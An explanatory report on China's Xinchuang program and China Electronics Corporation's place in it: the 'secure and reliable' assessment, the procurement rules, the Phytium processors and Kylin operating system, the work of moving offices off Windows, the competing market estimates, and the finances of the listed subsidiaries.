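# China Electronics Corporation and Xinchuang, China's program to replace foreign computing technology

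## What is Xinchuang, and how does the state direct purchases to Chinese suppliers?

Xinchuang is the Chinese state's program to replace foreign computing technology in government offices and in industries it considers critical. The name is short for a Chinese phrase meaning "information technology application innovation". The program works mostly through purchasing. State bodies decide which processors, operating systems and databases count as safe, and public buyers choose from those. China Electronics Corporation (CEC), a central-government group, sells products at several layers of the program, and analysts often call it the main supplier.

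The lowest layer is the processor. Each processor runs a fixed set of basic commands, called its instruction set, and software written for one instruction set does not run on another without conversion. The next layer is the machines (desktops, laptops, servers, printers), followed by the operating system, then databases and the middleware that connects them to applications. Office suites, email and document systems are at the top. Replacement is slow because the layers depend on one another. An agency that replaces an Intel desktop running Windows with one that has a Chinese Arm processor and a Linux-based system also needs new versions of nearly all the software its staff use.

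Chinese officials distrusted foreign computers well before the program had its present name. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 increased their worry about spying, and in 2014 the central government's purchasing office excluded Windows 8 from its orders. The ZTE case added a worry about supply. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years, because ZTE had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips, and within weeks it announced that it had stopped its main operations. It recovered only because Washington lifted the ban that July in return for a $1 billion fine and other concessions. Restrictions on Huawei followed in 2019.

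The rollout is usually described as "2+8+N". The 2 stands for the Communist Party and the government, the first customers. The 8 stands for eight industries, usually given as finance, telecoms, electricity, oil, transport, aviation and aerospace, healthcare, and education. N is everyone else. The formula is industry shorthand, not the wording of a published regulation, but it matches the state's leverage. Beijing can write purchasing rules for its own offices and instruct the companies it owns, but it has much less leverage over private manufacturers.

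### The approved list

A product enters the party-state market through the "secure and reliable" assessment (*anquan kekao*, or Anke for short). People in the trade often use Anke and Xinchuang interchangeably, according to a South China Morning Post report carried in World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*, though the assessment is only one part of the program.

Two state bodies issue the results: the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and the national testing centre for secrecy technology. In its *测评公告（2023年第36号）* (2023), the Evaluation Center describes itself as a national authority approved by the central leadership, with duties that include testing products and analysing software vulnerabilities. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that companies choose whether to submit a product. Only products that pass are listed, so a product missing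 from the list may have failed or never been submitted.

The examiners assess the developer as well as the product. The brokerage analysts He Chen and Huang Yijing (2024), in *安可测评结果出炉，信创订单有望释放*, describe an evaluation of core technology, security and capacity for continued development that covers design, manufacture, supply and after-sales service. Because speed is not the main criterion, a fast chip whose maker could lose a foreign licence may do worse than a slower one with a supply chain inside China.

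The two centres publish the results in numbered announcements, and each grade applies to a particular product. For example, the September 2026 announcement lists version V11 SP1 of CEC's Kylin server operating system at Level II, according to the vendor's press release on China.com, *银河麒麟高级服务器操作系统V11 SP1通过安全可靠测评II级评定* (2026). That grade does not automatically cover other versions of Kylin.

There are three levels, with Level III the highest. For years, no processor had rated above Level II. When the chip designer Loongson launched its 3C6000 server processor in June 2025, Shuai and Chu (2025), in *我国自主研发、自主可控!新一代国产通用处理器发布*, reported for the state broadcaster that the processor's Level II certificate was the highest grade at the time. The first processors reached Level III in September 2026. According to Tao (2026), in *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位*, a commentary in the trade outlet IT168, the Level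 III evaluation covers whether the key steps of design, development and production take place inside China, whether the intellectual property is in order, whether supply can continue, and whether the maker discloses known risks and supports the product after sale.

Tao does not explain what separates Level I from Level II, and Level II has covered some very different products, including Loongson's 3C6000 and Hygon's C86-4G. Loongson's chief designer, Hu Weiwu, told the state broadcaster that the 3C6000 used no foreign licence or supply chain. The C86-4G uses the x86 instruction set, which Intel and AMD control, and Tao doubts that its licensed technology would pass the closer scrutiny of Level III. The two chips did not necessarily face the same test, since the centres have revised their guide. The South China Morning Post's source referred to version 3.0 in May 2026, and Tao referred to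 version 4.0 in October. Even so, a buyer who knows only that a processor has Level II knows rather little about how far it depends on foreign companies.

Approval under the September 2026 list lasts three years from publication. After that, a vendor needs a current listing to keep selling on the basis of approval.

### How a listing becomes a condition of purchase

The obligation to buy assessed products comes from purchasing rules that the finance and industry ministries published in December 2023, not from the assessment itself. The main rule for office computers is the two ministries' notice on desktops, *关于印发《台式计算机政府采购需求标准（2023年版）》的通知* (2023), numbered Caiku [2023] 29. It requires party and government bodies from township level upward to specify in their purchasing requirements that the processor and operating system meet the "secure and reliable" assessment. The same requirement applies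 to public institutions directly under party committees and governments at those levels, and to institutions that provide support services to agencies. Other public buyers, which would normally include public hospitals and universities, may leave the condition out.

The clause sets no minimum level, so as worded, a Level I processor satisfies it as well as a Level III one. Tao sees buyers starting to compare levels instead of just checking that a processor is listed. The notice leaves some room for this, because buyers may set stricter requirements as long as these do not exceed their actual needs.

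Take a central ministry that wanted a desktop computer for a clerk in the spring of 2024. Central agencies pool such orders, and the purchasing office had just updated the permitted configurations. Yan, Fu and Huang (2024), in *政府采购需求标准更新，将加快我国信创产业的发展*, a note from Ping An Securities, date the update to 11 March. The configuration sheet, *中央国家机关台式计算机批量集中采购配置标准* (2024), gave the ministry seven options, each with a ceiling of 5,000 yuan (about $700):

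| Option | Processor brand | Minimum model | Minimum clock speed | Minimum cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loongson | 3A5000 | 2.3 GHz | 4 |
| 2 | Phytium | D2000 | 2.3 GHz | 8 |
| 3 | Zhaoxin | KX-U6780A | 2.7 GHz | 8 |
| 4 | Huawei Kunpeng | none given | none given | none given |
| 5 | Hygon | C86 3350 | 2.8 GHz | 8 |
| 6 | Sunway | WY831 | 2.5 GHz | 8 |
| 7 | Intel or AMD | Core i5-12500 or Ryzen 5 5600G | 2.1 GHz | 6 |

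A unit that chose the seventh option had to comply with "relevant management requirements", which the sheet did not spell out. The published rules did not ban Intel and AMD by name, and buyers with a justification could still choose them. For an ordinary clerk's computer, however, the assessment requirement directed buyers to the other six options.

If the ministry picked option 2, a machine with a processor from Phytium, the chip designer that CEC backs, it then had to fill in the rest of the specification. In the desktop standard, *台式计算机政府采购需求标准（2023年版）* (2023), an asterisk marks the items that every tender must include. Memory is one of them, with a minimum of 8 gigabytes, and bidders who offer more can earn extra points. The number of internal expansion slots has no asterisk, so the ministry could leave it out. If the order also included installation or systems integration, the ministry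 had to separate the hardware and software from the services as far as possible, and separation became mandatory once their value passed the threshold for formal procurement. This rule prevents a larger services contract from hiding the choice of computer.

Under the ministries' companion standard for operating systems, *操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023年版）* (2023), suppliers can bid with only a written promise that their product meets the tender. Buyers are not allowed to test the product or demand a test report at this stage. They inspect it on delivery, hire a qualified laboratory if necessary, and pursue the supplier for breach of contract if the product is not what was promised. The approved list makes this workable because a purchasing officer can compare the processor and operating system version with a public announcement without testing anything. The rules leave it to officers to do this carefully,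 and it is unclear whether those in small towns do.

### The rules in order

The earliest known order with a timetable is not public. The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that the Communist Party's Central Office had told government offices and public institutions to remove foreign computer equipment and software within three years, with 30 percent to be removed in 2020, 50 percent in 2021 and 20 percent in 2022. The newspaper took the figures from brokerage analysts.

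Document 79 extended the effort from offices to state-owned companies. It too is known only from the press. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2024 that the directive, dated September 2022, required these companies to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter. According to the paper's sources, senior officials and executives could read the document but not copy it. Outsiders therefore cannot check how it defines foreign software, what exceptions it allows or what happens to a company that misses the deadline.

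The December 2023 rules were public and came in two parts. The ministries wrote seven product standards, covering desktops, laptops, all-in-one computers, workstations, general-purpose servers, operating systems and databases. The operating-system notice is dated 16 December. On 26 December the evaluation centre issued its first list, number 1 of 2023, which covered processors, operating systems and databases (Hsiao, *China unveiled secure list of CPU, OS, DMBS*). The Financial Times later counted 18 processors on it, including chips from Huawei and Phytium. On 11 January, Chongqing's finance bureau (2024) forwarded all seven standards to its district bureaus, municipal departments and purchasing agents and instructed them to comply.

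In September 2025 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published a notice that added a price preference. From 1 January 2026, domestic products get a 20 percent price advantage when they compete with foreign ones in government tenders, so evaluators treat a domestic bid of 5,000 yuan as if it were 4,000. The notice covers government purchasing in general, not just computers, and it defines a domestic product by where production takes place, so a foreign company's factory in China can qualify. For Xinchuang purchases, the approved list remains the stronger instrument. A laptop that a foreign brand assembles in China might earn the discount but still be ineligible for a county party office because its processor is not on the list.

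In December 2025 TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed a report that the authorities had added Chinese AI processors to an unreleased procurement list. On 26 May 2026 the two assessment bodies opened a public category for chips that train and run AI models, with nine products at Level I, according to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026). Two were from Huawei, the Ascend 310 and 910, and two were from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, the Zhenwu M530 and M890. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* names the makers of the other five as Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads.

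*China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) points out that two well-known designers, Cambricon and the Baidu-backed Kunlunxin, were missing from the list. The South China Morning Post's source thought they could lose business as a result where buyers apply Xinchuang requirements. Kunlunxin's M100 chip entered the next list at Level I, while Huawei's newer Ascend 950 reached Level II. Tao mistakenly treats the AI category as new in that later list, though it had appeared four months earlier.

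That list, number 3 of 2026, dates from 20 September and is the latest known. The three processors at Level III are Loongson's 3A6000(C) and 3C3000 and Huawei's Kunpeng 950. The Level II processors that Tao names come from Zhaoxin, Hygon, Huawei (the Kirin 9001X, for desktops and laptops) and a company in the CETC group, which is separate from CEC. Phytium made none of these processors, though its earlier approvals may still be in force. The assessment has also expanded to printer controller chips. Two of them, the KP3701 and SN2701, passed at Level I, according to CNFOL's *通过国家级安全可靠测评 奔图科技加速信创国产替代进程* (2026), an article about their maker, Pantum.

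The first approvals, listed on 26 December 2023, will lapse on 26 December 2026 if the three-year term applies to them. As of early December, no general renewal or extension was known, and it was unclear how many of the original products had since gained a fresh listing. Vendors can submit newer versions, as KylinSoft did with V11 SP1. Computers already in use should be unaffected, because the December 2023 rules apply to purchases. A supplier would face difficulty if it still sells a processor or database from the first list and has nothing newer on a later one. From January 2027, it would be relying on an expired entry when it promises a township government that the product meets the assessment.

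## What does CEC supply, and which of its companies make it?

CEC's companies sell processors, operating systems, computers and printers, and build government systems. Each line of business belongs to a separate company with its own shareholders. CEC controls some of these companies and holds minority stakes in others, including Phytium, which designs the processors.

The government formed CEC in 1989 from enterprises of the former Ministry of Electronics Industry. CEC's accounts for 2022 give 26 May 1989 as the start of its operating term. CEC is wholly state-owned, and its parent is the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which holds the central government's companies. Besides computing, CEC's registered business includes property development, exhibitions and the sale of clothing.

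CEC is easy to confuse with China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), which is best known for radar and other military electronics. The government formed CETC from research institutes in 2002. The two groups compete in Xinchuang, where CETC controls the database maker Kingbase, for example.

### The ownership chain

CEC holds its main listed subsidiaries through a holding company, China Electronics Co. Ltd. In December 2020 CEC transferred its shares in China Great Wall, the computer maker, to the holding company without payment, according to China Great Wall's *2024年年度报告* (2025), its annual report for 2024. CEC remained the ultimate controller.

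At the end of 2025, the holding company owned 39.35 percent of Great Wall, and a CEC investment subsidiary owned another 0.78 percent (China Great Wall, 2026). Together, these stakes of about 40 percent give CEC control, because the next largest shareholder had only 1.32 percent. Control did not change in the first half of 2026, according to China Great Wall's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026).

CEC's ownership of Phytium is less direct. CEC, the Tianjin authorities and an institute linked to the National University of Defense Technology set up Phytium in 2014. Great Wall bought 35 percent from two other CEC companies in 2019, and later investors diluted that to about 28 percent. Great Wall is still the largest shareholder (Pacific Securities analyst Cao, 2026, *业绩大幅改善，围绕飞腾 CPU 布局 AI 算力*), but Phytium is not its subsidiary. Multiplying CEC's stake in Great Wall by Great Wall's stake in Phytium gives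 CEC an economic interest of at most about 11 percent through Great Wall. CEC probably has more influence over Phytium than that figure suggests, because Great Wall is also a big customer. It bought 451 million yuan (about $63 million) of goods from Phytium in 2024, making Phytium its second-largest supplier.

The software companies form another branch. At the end of 2025, China Electronics Co. Ltd. held 27.07 percent of China Software, CEC itself held 13.09 percent and the investment subsidiary held 2.41 percent, according to China Software's annual report summary (*2025 年年度报告摘要*). Together they held 42.57 percent. CEC and the investment subsidiary together added about 90 million shares during the year.

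China Software in turn controls KylinSoft, which makes the Kylin operating system. It held about 40 percent of KylinSoft according to its 2023 accounts, though the stake may have changed since. China Software's *2025 年度董事会工作报告* (2026), a report by its board, calls KylinSoft an important subsidiary. In October 2025 the board nominated directors for KylinSoft and, at the same meeting, approved closing two of KylinSoft's regional subsidiaries. Great Wall has no comparable formal control over Phytium. CEC therefore has firmer control of the operating system than of the processor, although its marketing presents the two as a pair.

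### What Great Wall makes

Great Wall is the group's hardware manufacturer. It makes desktops, laptops, servers, network switches and printers for government offices, and self-service terminals for bank branches. The company says 117 banks had accepted its Xinchuang terminals for trials by the end of 2025. Much of its business is unrelated to Xinchuang, including power supplies for servers and desktops, laptops for international brands, and communications equipment for the military.

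Not all Great Wall computers contain Phytium processors. In 2024 the company launched 15 general-purpose servers with Phytium, Huawei Kunpeng or Hygon processors, and added desktops and laptops with Hygon, Zhaoxin and Loongson chips. Great Wall says a wider range helps it in tenders. An agency that asks for Hygon processors can still buy its computers from CEC, but the processor sale goes to a competitor.

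### PKS, layer by layer

CEC calls its combined platform PKS, which stands for Phytium, Kylin and security. CEC first promoted the processor and operating system together as "PK" and added the security layer later.

The processor runs programs and also contains circuits for encryption. The Kylin operating system runs on the processor, divides memory and processor time among programs, manages files, and communicates with screens, printers and networks. Both have security functions. When the computer starts, a protected component checks the first piece of start-up software against a stored reference value. That software checks the next piece, and so on until Kylin is running. If someone has altered the start-up software, the value no longer matches and the computer can stop the start-up. Once Kylin is running, administrators can also restrict which programs may run and which files each may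 open. CEC presents this as protection built into the computer, unlike antivirus software that a user adds afterwards.

Bundling a processor with an operating system makes commercial sense mostly because it reduces testing. The six Chinese processor brands on the central government's 2024 configuration sheet use four instruction sets. Phytium and Kunpeng use Arm, Hygon and Zhaoxin use x86, and Loongson and Sunway each have their own. A software company therefore needs at least four builds of its program to serve all six. A printer maker that supports six processors and three operating systems has 18 combinations to check. If an agency settles on Phytium and Kylin, its suppliers can concentrate on one combination. Faults are also easier to trace, because the chip designer and the operating system maker have already tested their products together.

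CEC supports this work with office space as well as engineering. Great Wall hosts PKS partner companies in its business parks, where they can adapt their products side by side.

The bundle is optional, however. China Software lists Phytium, Kunpeng, Loongson, Sunway, Zhaoxin and Hygon among the processors that Kylin supports. This widens Kylin's market but weakens the reason to choose Phytium, because an agency can run Kylin on a different processor.

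### Phytium's current processors

Phytium's desktop processor, the D3000, is meant for ordinary office computers. It has eight cores, each able to run its own stream of instructions, and runs at up to 2.5 gigahertz. Great Wall expected D3000 desktops to make up more than half of its office computer sales.

Great Wall claims a 2.5-fold performance improvement over its previous generation. The new processor has the same number of cores as the earlier D2000 and a clock speed less than 10% higher, so most of any such gain must come from a better core design and faster memory. Great Wall does not name the test it used, so the figure is a poor guide to how much faster everyday office software will run.

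The S5000C is the server processor. Its largest version has 64 cores at about 2.1 gigahertz, and smaller versions have 32 or 16 cores. A server handles requests from many users at once, so it gains more from extra cores than from a slightly faster clock. Great Wall developed its S5000C machines for internet companies, telecoms and finance, and expected them to be its main server products for three to four years.

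Great Wall also sells an AI server that combines the S5000C with eight Chinese-made graphics cards. The cards do most of the AI calculation, and the processor prepares data and coordinates the work. KylinSoft supplies a version of its operating system for such servers.

### Kylin and its predecessors

Kylin began in the early 2000s at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, a military university also involved in Phytium's origins. Early versions drew on FreeBSD, an American open-source system, before the developers moved to Linux. Another company, China Standard Software, sold a Linux system called NeoKylin. China Software held stakes in the businesses behind both systems and combined them as KylinSoft in 2020. Version 10, released that August, merged the two products, and version 11 followed in August 2025.

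The desktop edition of KylinSoft's operating system has a taskbar and start menu that look familiar to Windows users. It installs software in the package format that Debian and Ubuntu use. The server edition runs databases, websites and virtual machines, and uses the package format associated with Red Hat. Suppliers therefore have to package and test a program separately for each edition, even if the processor's instruction set is the same. KylinSoft also makes versions for industrial equipment.

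According to China Software, KylinSoft had recorded 8.36 million compatible items by April 2026, more than 7.36 million of them software and more than 1 million hardware. The number of different products is probably smaller, because a program that works on several processors or Kylin versions may well be counted several times. China Software does not explain the counting method. An agency still has to check whether its own tax program or card reader is on the list.

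### Databases and government systems

CEC is weaker in databases. The best-known database company linked to it is Dameng, a listed company in Wuhan, but China Software's audited accounts for 2025 classify Dameng as an associate, meaning that China Software has influence over it but does not control it. The stake was on the parent company's books at about 700 million yuan. China Software also has a stake in a smaller database company, Esgyn (易鲸捷), but had written the stake down to zero by the end of 2025.

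China Software earns about twice as much revenue from systems integration as from basic software, which is mainly Kylin. It designs, builds and maintains systems for tax, customs, public finance, courts and the party's discipline inspectors. It works on the third and fourth phases of Golden Tax, the national tax administration system, and writes software for the finance ministry and several provincial finance departments. It wins projects through open tenders and single-source procurement, in which the buyer negotiates with one supplier.

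Other companies that CEC controls can also take part in such projects, including a cloud provider, the network equipment maker Maipu, and Digital Guangdong, which builds online government services for Guangdong province. The companies also trade with one another. In 2025 China Software sold about 1.07 billion yuan of goods and services, about a fifth of China Software's revenue, to a sister company, China Software Information System Engineering. It also bought about 126 million yuan worth from a Great Wall subsidiary. Adding up the revenue of CEC's companies to measure its Xinchuang business will therefore count some sales twice.

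China Software, KylinSoft and Great Wall are also linked financially as partners in an investment partnership known as the Xinchuang Community, according to a China Software filing of December 2025. The partners agreed then to reduce the partnership's capital from 920 million to 800 million yuan.

### Moving an office from Windows to Kylin

Suppose the ministry in the purchasing example replaces the clerk's Intel computer, which runs Windows, with a Great Wall desktop that has a Phytium processor and runs Kylin. Installing the machine takes about an hour. Most of the work comes before that, starting with a list of every program, device and document template the clerk's department uses.

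A Windows program fails on the new computer because it is built for Intel's instruction set and because it calls Windows functions that Kylin does not provide. If the ministry or its supplier has the source code, developers can replace those calls with Linux equivalents, recompile the program for Arm and test it again. A system that runs in a web browser usually needs less work, unless it depends on old Internet Explorer plug-ins.

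If a program's source code isn't available, the ministry can try emulation. One layer of software translates the Windows calls, and another converts Intel instructions into Arm instructions while the program runs. Both layers can slow the program down or make it fail. The ministry could also leave the program on a Windows server and let the clerk use it remotely, but this keeps the foreign software in service. Hygon and Zhaoxin processors use x86, so they wouldn't need the instruction conversion, though the Windows calls would still have to be handled. Needing that conversion is a practical disadvantage for Phytium in offices with a lot of old software.

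Devices are harder to emulate. Each needs a driver, a small program that lets the operating system control it, and Windows drivers do not work on Kylin. The manufacturers of the clerk's printer, scanner and electronic signature key must each supply a driver for Kylin on Arm. If a manufacturer has stopped supporting an old scanner, the ministry has to replace the scanner. CEC can sell printers here too, through Great Wall.

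The clerk's documents also need checking. A Chinese office suite such as WPS opens most Microsoft Office files, but fonts, tables and page breaks can shift, and spreadsheets with macros may need rewriting. Official documents that must keep an exact layout may have to be converted to OFD, China's national equivalent of PDF. If the department's main system uses an Oracle database, engineers have to convert its tables and stored procedures, then run the old and new systems side by side until their results match.

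Agencies can limit the risk by replacing first the systems whose failure would do little harm. China Software's board says Xinchuang software has moved from non-core systems to secondary ones and is now moving towards core systems. The clerk's email would be replaced early, and the ministry's main case-handling system late.

Staff need training in ordinary tasks, such as finding shared folders, choosing a Chinese input method and printing double-sided. Support technicians need more training because they have to learn new tools for user accounts, updates and faults. A careful ministry will also keep a few Windows machines until every old program has a working replacement.

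## How much has been bought, and is CEC still the main supplier?

There is no official public count of Xinchuang purchases. The available figures come from vendors, brokerages and market research firms, some of which count processors shipped to computer makers, while others count computers delivered, contracts awarded or copies of an operating system installed. The figures broadly agree on when buying sped up and slowed down, but not on how much the state has bought. CEC was among the biggest early suppliers. By 2025 it had lost the lead in processors, and its best claim to leadership was in operating systems.

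### The purchasing waves

The first purchases were for pilots in which agencies tried Chinese computers for email and electronic documents. Large orders began in 2020, the first year of the three-year timetable reported by the Financial Times. Phytium said it delivered about 1.5 million processors to its customers that year, though some probably went into servers and industrial equipment instead of office computers.

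Growth was still very fast in 2021. *两大信创央企巨头 CEC、CETC 资产梳理及近况跟踪* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a Galaxy Securities note, reports that KylinSoft's revenue in the first half of that year was almost six times what it had been a year earlier, and Phytium's was three and a half times as high. Over the first nine months, Great Wall's revenue rose 59 percent and China Software's rose 96 percent. The pandemic had disrupted business in early 2020, which probably inflates these growth figures, but it cannot explain growth on that scale.

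State-owned companies bought heavily in 2022, and then the market slowed. The Dongguan Securities note *信创迎来发展新机遇，基础软件替换空间广阔* (Lu, Luo and Chen, 2025) cites an estimate that the market grew only 7.7 percent in 2023. The analysts explain that buyers needed time to install and test what they had ordered, and that a weak economy made companies cautious about new projects. Local governments were also short of money. In November 2024 Beijing approved a 10 trillion yuan debt-relief package for them, which the analysts expected to revive purchasing.

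The next wave reached lower levels of government and more industries. By April 2025, according to Lu and colleagues, replacement in party and government bodies was moving into counties and from document systems to the systems that run public services. Banks and insurers were ahead of the other critical industries, followed by telecoms and electricity, while hospitals and schools were mostly still running pilots. The analysts put the 2024 replacement rate for databases at about 80 percent in party and government bodies, 40 percent in the non-core systems of financial companies, and under 5 percent in healthcare.

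Much of the office equipment was still foreign. In January 2025, brokerage analysts estimated that party and government bodies had more than 20 million machines left to replace, and expected a three-year round of purchases. That would require nearly 7 million machines a year. Canalys' *How much potential is in the information innovation PC market* (2024) puts all desktop and laptop shipments to government and education in 2023 at 2.72 million. Either the 20 million includes equipment that Canalys does not count, or three years is too short.

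Canalys found that just over 5 percent of those shipments used processors from the central government's procurement list, which would be about 140,000 machines. That seems low after several years of large orders. In Canalys's data for 2020, the makers too small to be named, including Great Wall, sold only about 90,000 computers in total. Canalys may well have missed many Xinchuang machines, so its 5 percent is better treated as a low estimate of the program's share.

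### What the 61 percent counts

The most recent procurement figure comes from *CPU self-sufficiency* (Xie, 2026), a one-page chart from Sinolytics, a consultancy that specialises in China. It reports that domestic processors accounted for 61 percent of public-sector desktop purchases in 2025, compared with about 20 percent of China's processor market as a whole. The chart lists the government's procurement website and Donghai Securities, a brokerage, as its sources.

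The 61 percent figure covers only one year's desktop purchases, so it leaves out laptops, servers and every machine bought earlier. If an office with 1,000 Intel desktops replaces 200 of them in a year at the 2025 rate, 122 of the new machines will have Chinese processors. That is about 12 percent of all the office's desktops.

The 20 percent is not directly comparable either, because it covers the whole processor market, including private companies and households. The gap between the two figures therefore reflects differences in the products as well as the effect of state purchasing rules. Xie does not say whether the 61 percent is a share of computers, money or contracts. Agencies' secret purchases, which are the most likely to involve Chinese processors, would probably be missing from a public website.

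Canalys's 5 percent for 2023 and Sinolytics's 61 percent for 2025 cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, because Canalys counted manufacturers' shipments of desktops and laptops, with education included, while Sinolytics counted only desktop purchases. A sharp increase is still plausible, given the December 2023 purchasing rules.

The agencies behind the remaining 39 percent of desktop purchases may still have followed the rules, because public hospitals and universities are normally allowed to leave the approved-list condition out of their tenders. In 2026 Shanghai's government procurement platform still offered a desktop with an Intel Core i5 processor and Windows 11 for 5,220 yuan (about $730). Public buyers could therefore order such a machine, but the listing does not show how many did.

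### Why estimates of market size differ

Estimates of the Xinchuang market differ by a factor of several hundred. The lowest counts only winning bids, which Lu and colleagues put at just over 4.8 billion yuan for 2024, with 86 percent from party and government bodies and the eight critical industries. They also cite a research firm's estimate of 1.54 trillion yuan for the whole market in 2023 and its forecast of 2.66 trillion for 2026.

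Forecasts made at different times also differ. The Galaxy note from Wu and colleagues cites an estimate of 161.7 billion yuan for 2020 and a forecast of 800 billion for 2025. The growth rates in the Dongguan note imply about 2.1 trillion for 2025, and another brokerage expected 2.34 trillion yuan.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each estimate includes. A count of winning bids misses direct purchases, orders under existing framework agreements and contracts that do not mention Xinchuang. The trillion-yuan estimates cover cloud services, network equipment, business applications and security products, and may include sales that would have gone to Chinese companies even without the program.

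By a rough calculation, office computers can account for only a small part of the larger figure. If all 2.72 million machines in Canalys's count had cost 5,000 yuan, the central government's ceiling for an ordinary desktop, they would have cost 13.6 billion yuan in total, less than 1 percent of the 1.54 trillion estimate for the same year. The trillion-yuan figures are too broad to show how much foreign technology the state has replaced, and the bid total covers too little of the program to measure it.

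### CEC's position in each layer

CEC's claim to lead rests partly on the range of its products. Lu and colleagues describe four main groups of suppliers, built around CEC, CETC, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute and Huawei, and say that CEC has a complete chain of products from processors to security software. But a company can supply every layer without being the largest seller in any of them, so CEC's sales have to be compared with its rivals' in each layer separately.

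**Processors.** Xie names Huawei's Kunpeng and Hygon as the leaders in the public sector and attributes their position to better performance, more mature software and wider acceptance by buyers. The article's text gives no percentage for either company. Donghai Securities, one of the chart's two sources, is not neutral about Hygon. Its report *海光信息（688041）* (Fang, Dong and Fang, 2025) calls Hygon a leading maker of domestic processors and recommends buying its shares.

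A 2025 article on the news site Huanqiu makes a competing claim for desktops, putting Zhaoxin's share of Xinchuang PCs at 40 to 50 percent. The article is promotional and gives no source for the number. Both claims could be true if Kunpeng and Hygon lead mainly in servers and Zhaoxin leads in desktops. Phytium would not be in first place under either claim.

The strongest evidence comes from Great Wall, CEC's own computer maker. In its 2024 report, Great Wall calls the Kunpeng and Hygon processors in its newer servers "mainstream" options. It also says that its machines with Phytium's S5000C won a much larger share of the tenders they entered that year, and that it aims to increase Phytium's share of the Xinchuang market. So Phytium was still winning orders, but Great Wall could no longer rely on it alone.

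**Operating systems.** CEC has a stronger claim to be the main supplier of operating systems. Lu and colleagues estimate that KylinSoft and its rival UnionTech together hold about 90 percent of the market for commercial Chinese operating systems. They report that by 2024 Kylin had ranked first in China's Linux market for 13 years in a row.

UnionTech claims the lead on desktops. By 2024 it had counted a cumulative total of more than 8 million installations of its system, UOS, on computers with Chinese processors, though some of those computers may no longer be in use. China Software's 2025 annual summary includes revenue for Kylin but no installation count. On servers, the market research firm IDC expected openEuler, an open-source system that Huawei started, to take half of new installations in China in 2024 and pass 10 million in total. Other companies, including KylinSoft, build their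 own products on openEuler, so some installations may count towards both openEuler and those products. Kylin is clearly one of the top two commercial systems, but its lead over UnionTech on desktops is unproven.

**Complete computers.** Great Wall calls its range of secure computers the broadest and strongest in China. Canalys gives a different picture of desktop and laptop shipments to government and education, in percent:

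| Maker | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 85.8 | 51.1 | 45.6 |
| Dell | 6.4 | 23.8 | 16.1 |
| Huawei | 0.2 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Tongfang | 0.0 | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| HP | 4.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Others | 3.6 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

The table doesn't name Great Wall, so by these figures its share in 2023 was at most the 10 percent held by all unnamed makers together. Most of the computers in the table had Intel or AMD processors, so Great Wall's share of Xinchuang machines alone could have been much higher. Even so, Lenovo and Huawei had approved products and far larger sales to public buyers.

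Great Wall reports selling about 79 million units in its computing business in 2024, but this figure does not show how many computers it sold. Most of the units must be power supplies and other parts, since the total is many times the number of computers the whole Chinese government buys in a year.

**Systems integration.** China Software has a strong position in tax, where it works on the national system, but it was not the largest integrator even during the boom. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2021 was 4.4 billion yuan, compared with 7.0 billion for CETC's Taiji, according to Wu and colleagues. The comparison is rough because both companies also do other work. China Software's revenue from government systems fell 8 percent in 2025, to 3.4 billion yuan.

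### What the accounts show

CEC's two main listed Xinchuang companies lost money in each of the last three full years, while Hygon's profit doubled. Chinese listed companies also publish a second profit figure that leaves out one-off items, such as gains from selling assets and some government subsidies. In the table, a minus sign marks a loss, and all amounts are in millions of yuan:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 without one-off items |
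|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Wall | −977 | −1,479 | −56 | −650 |
| China Software | −233 | −413 | −41 | −56 |
| Hygon | 1,263 | 1,931 | 2,545 | 2,305 |

Great Wall's underlying loss fell to 650 million yuan in 2025, from 1,480 million a year earlier. One-off gains of 594 million covered most of the remaining loss, so the company almost broke even, but the business improved much less than its headline result did. About 418 million of the gains fell in the second quarter, turning what would have been a loss of 120 million into a reported profit of 298 million. Another 147 million came in the first quarter, probably in large part from subsidies.

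Great Wall blames its 2024 loss on restructuring costs and stronger competition, which lowered its margins. It also wrote down inventory, equipment and other assets by 694 million yuan, equal to nearly half of its pre-tax loss. Not all of the loss was related to Xinchuang, because sales of military and other specialised equipment fell by more than a third.

Great Wall's main computer and server subsidiary lost 415 million yuan in 2024 on revenue of 6.9 billion. Its power supply subsidiary made a profit of 417 million on revenue of 5.4 billion, selling a component that goes into computers whichever processor they use.

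Great Wall had also planned for more demand than it got. In January 2022 it raised almost 4 billion yuan from investors, and by the end of 2024 it had spent 40 percent of it. The largest project, a set of production lines for Chinese computers, had a budget of 1.3 billion yuan, of which Great Wall had spent 353 million. The lines in operation had lost a total of 42 million. The company says demand slowed and sales fell short of expectations.

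Two other projects, key chip development (allotted 300 million yuan) and Xinchuang cloud projects in important regions (700 million), had received none of the money. Great Wall was reviewing whether they were still feasible, citing changes in the market and in its own strategy. Chip development may still have continued, because Phytium designs its processors separately and Great Wall could have used other funds. But the unspent money and the review show that the company had lost confidence in plans it had presented to investors at the height of the boom. In January 2026 the board again allowed Great Wall to use up to 1.6 billion yuan of the unspent money as temporary working capital.

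Great Wall's results improved again in early 2026. First-quarter revenue rose 13 percent to 3.2 billion yuan, and its loss excluding one-off items shrank from 307 million to 97 million yuan. Its stock of parts and finished goods grew by 45 percent in three months, to 7.8 billion yuan. The company calls this strategic stockpiling, so it may expect larger orders or worry about supply. If the orders do not come, it could face more write-downs.

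China Software's basic software, mainly Kylin, brought in 1.63 billion yuan in 2025, 13 percent more than the year before. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 81 percent, compared with 24 percent for government systems. In the first nine months, KylinSoft earned 203 million yuan on revenue of 910 million, according to China Software.

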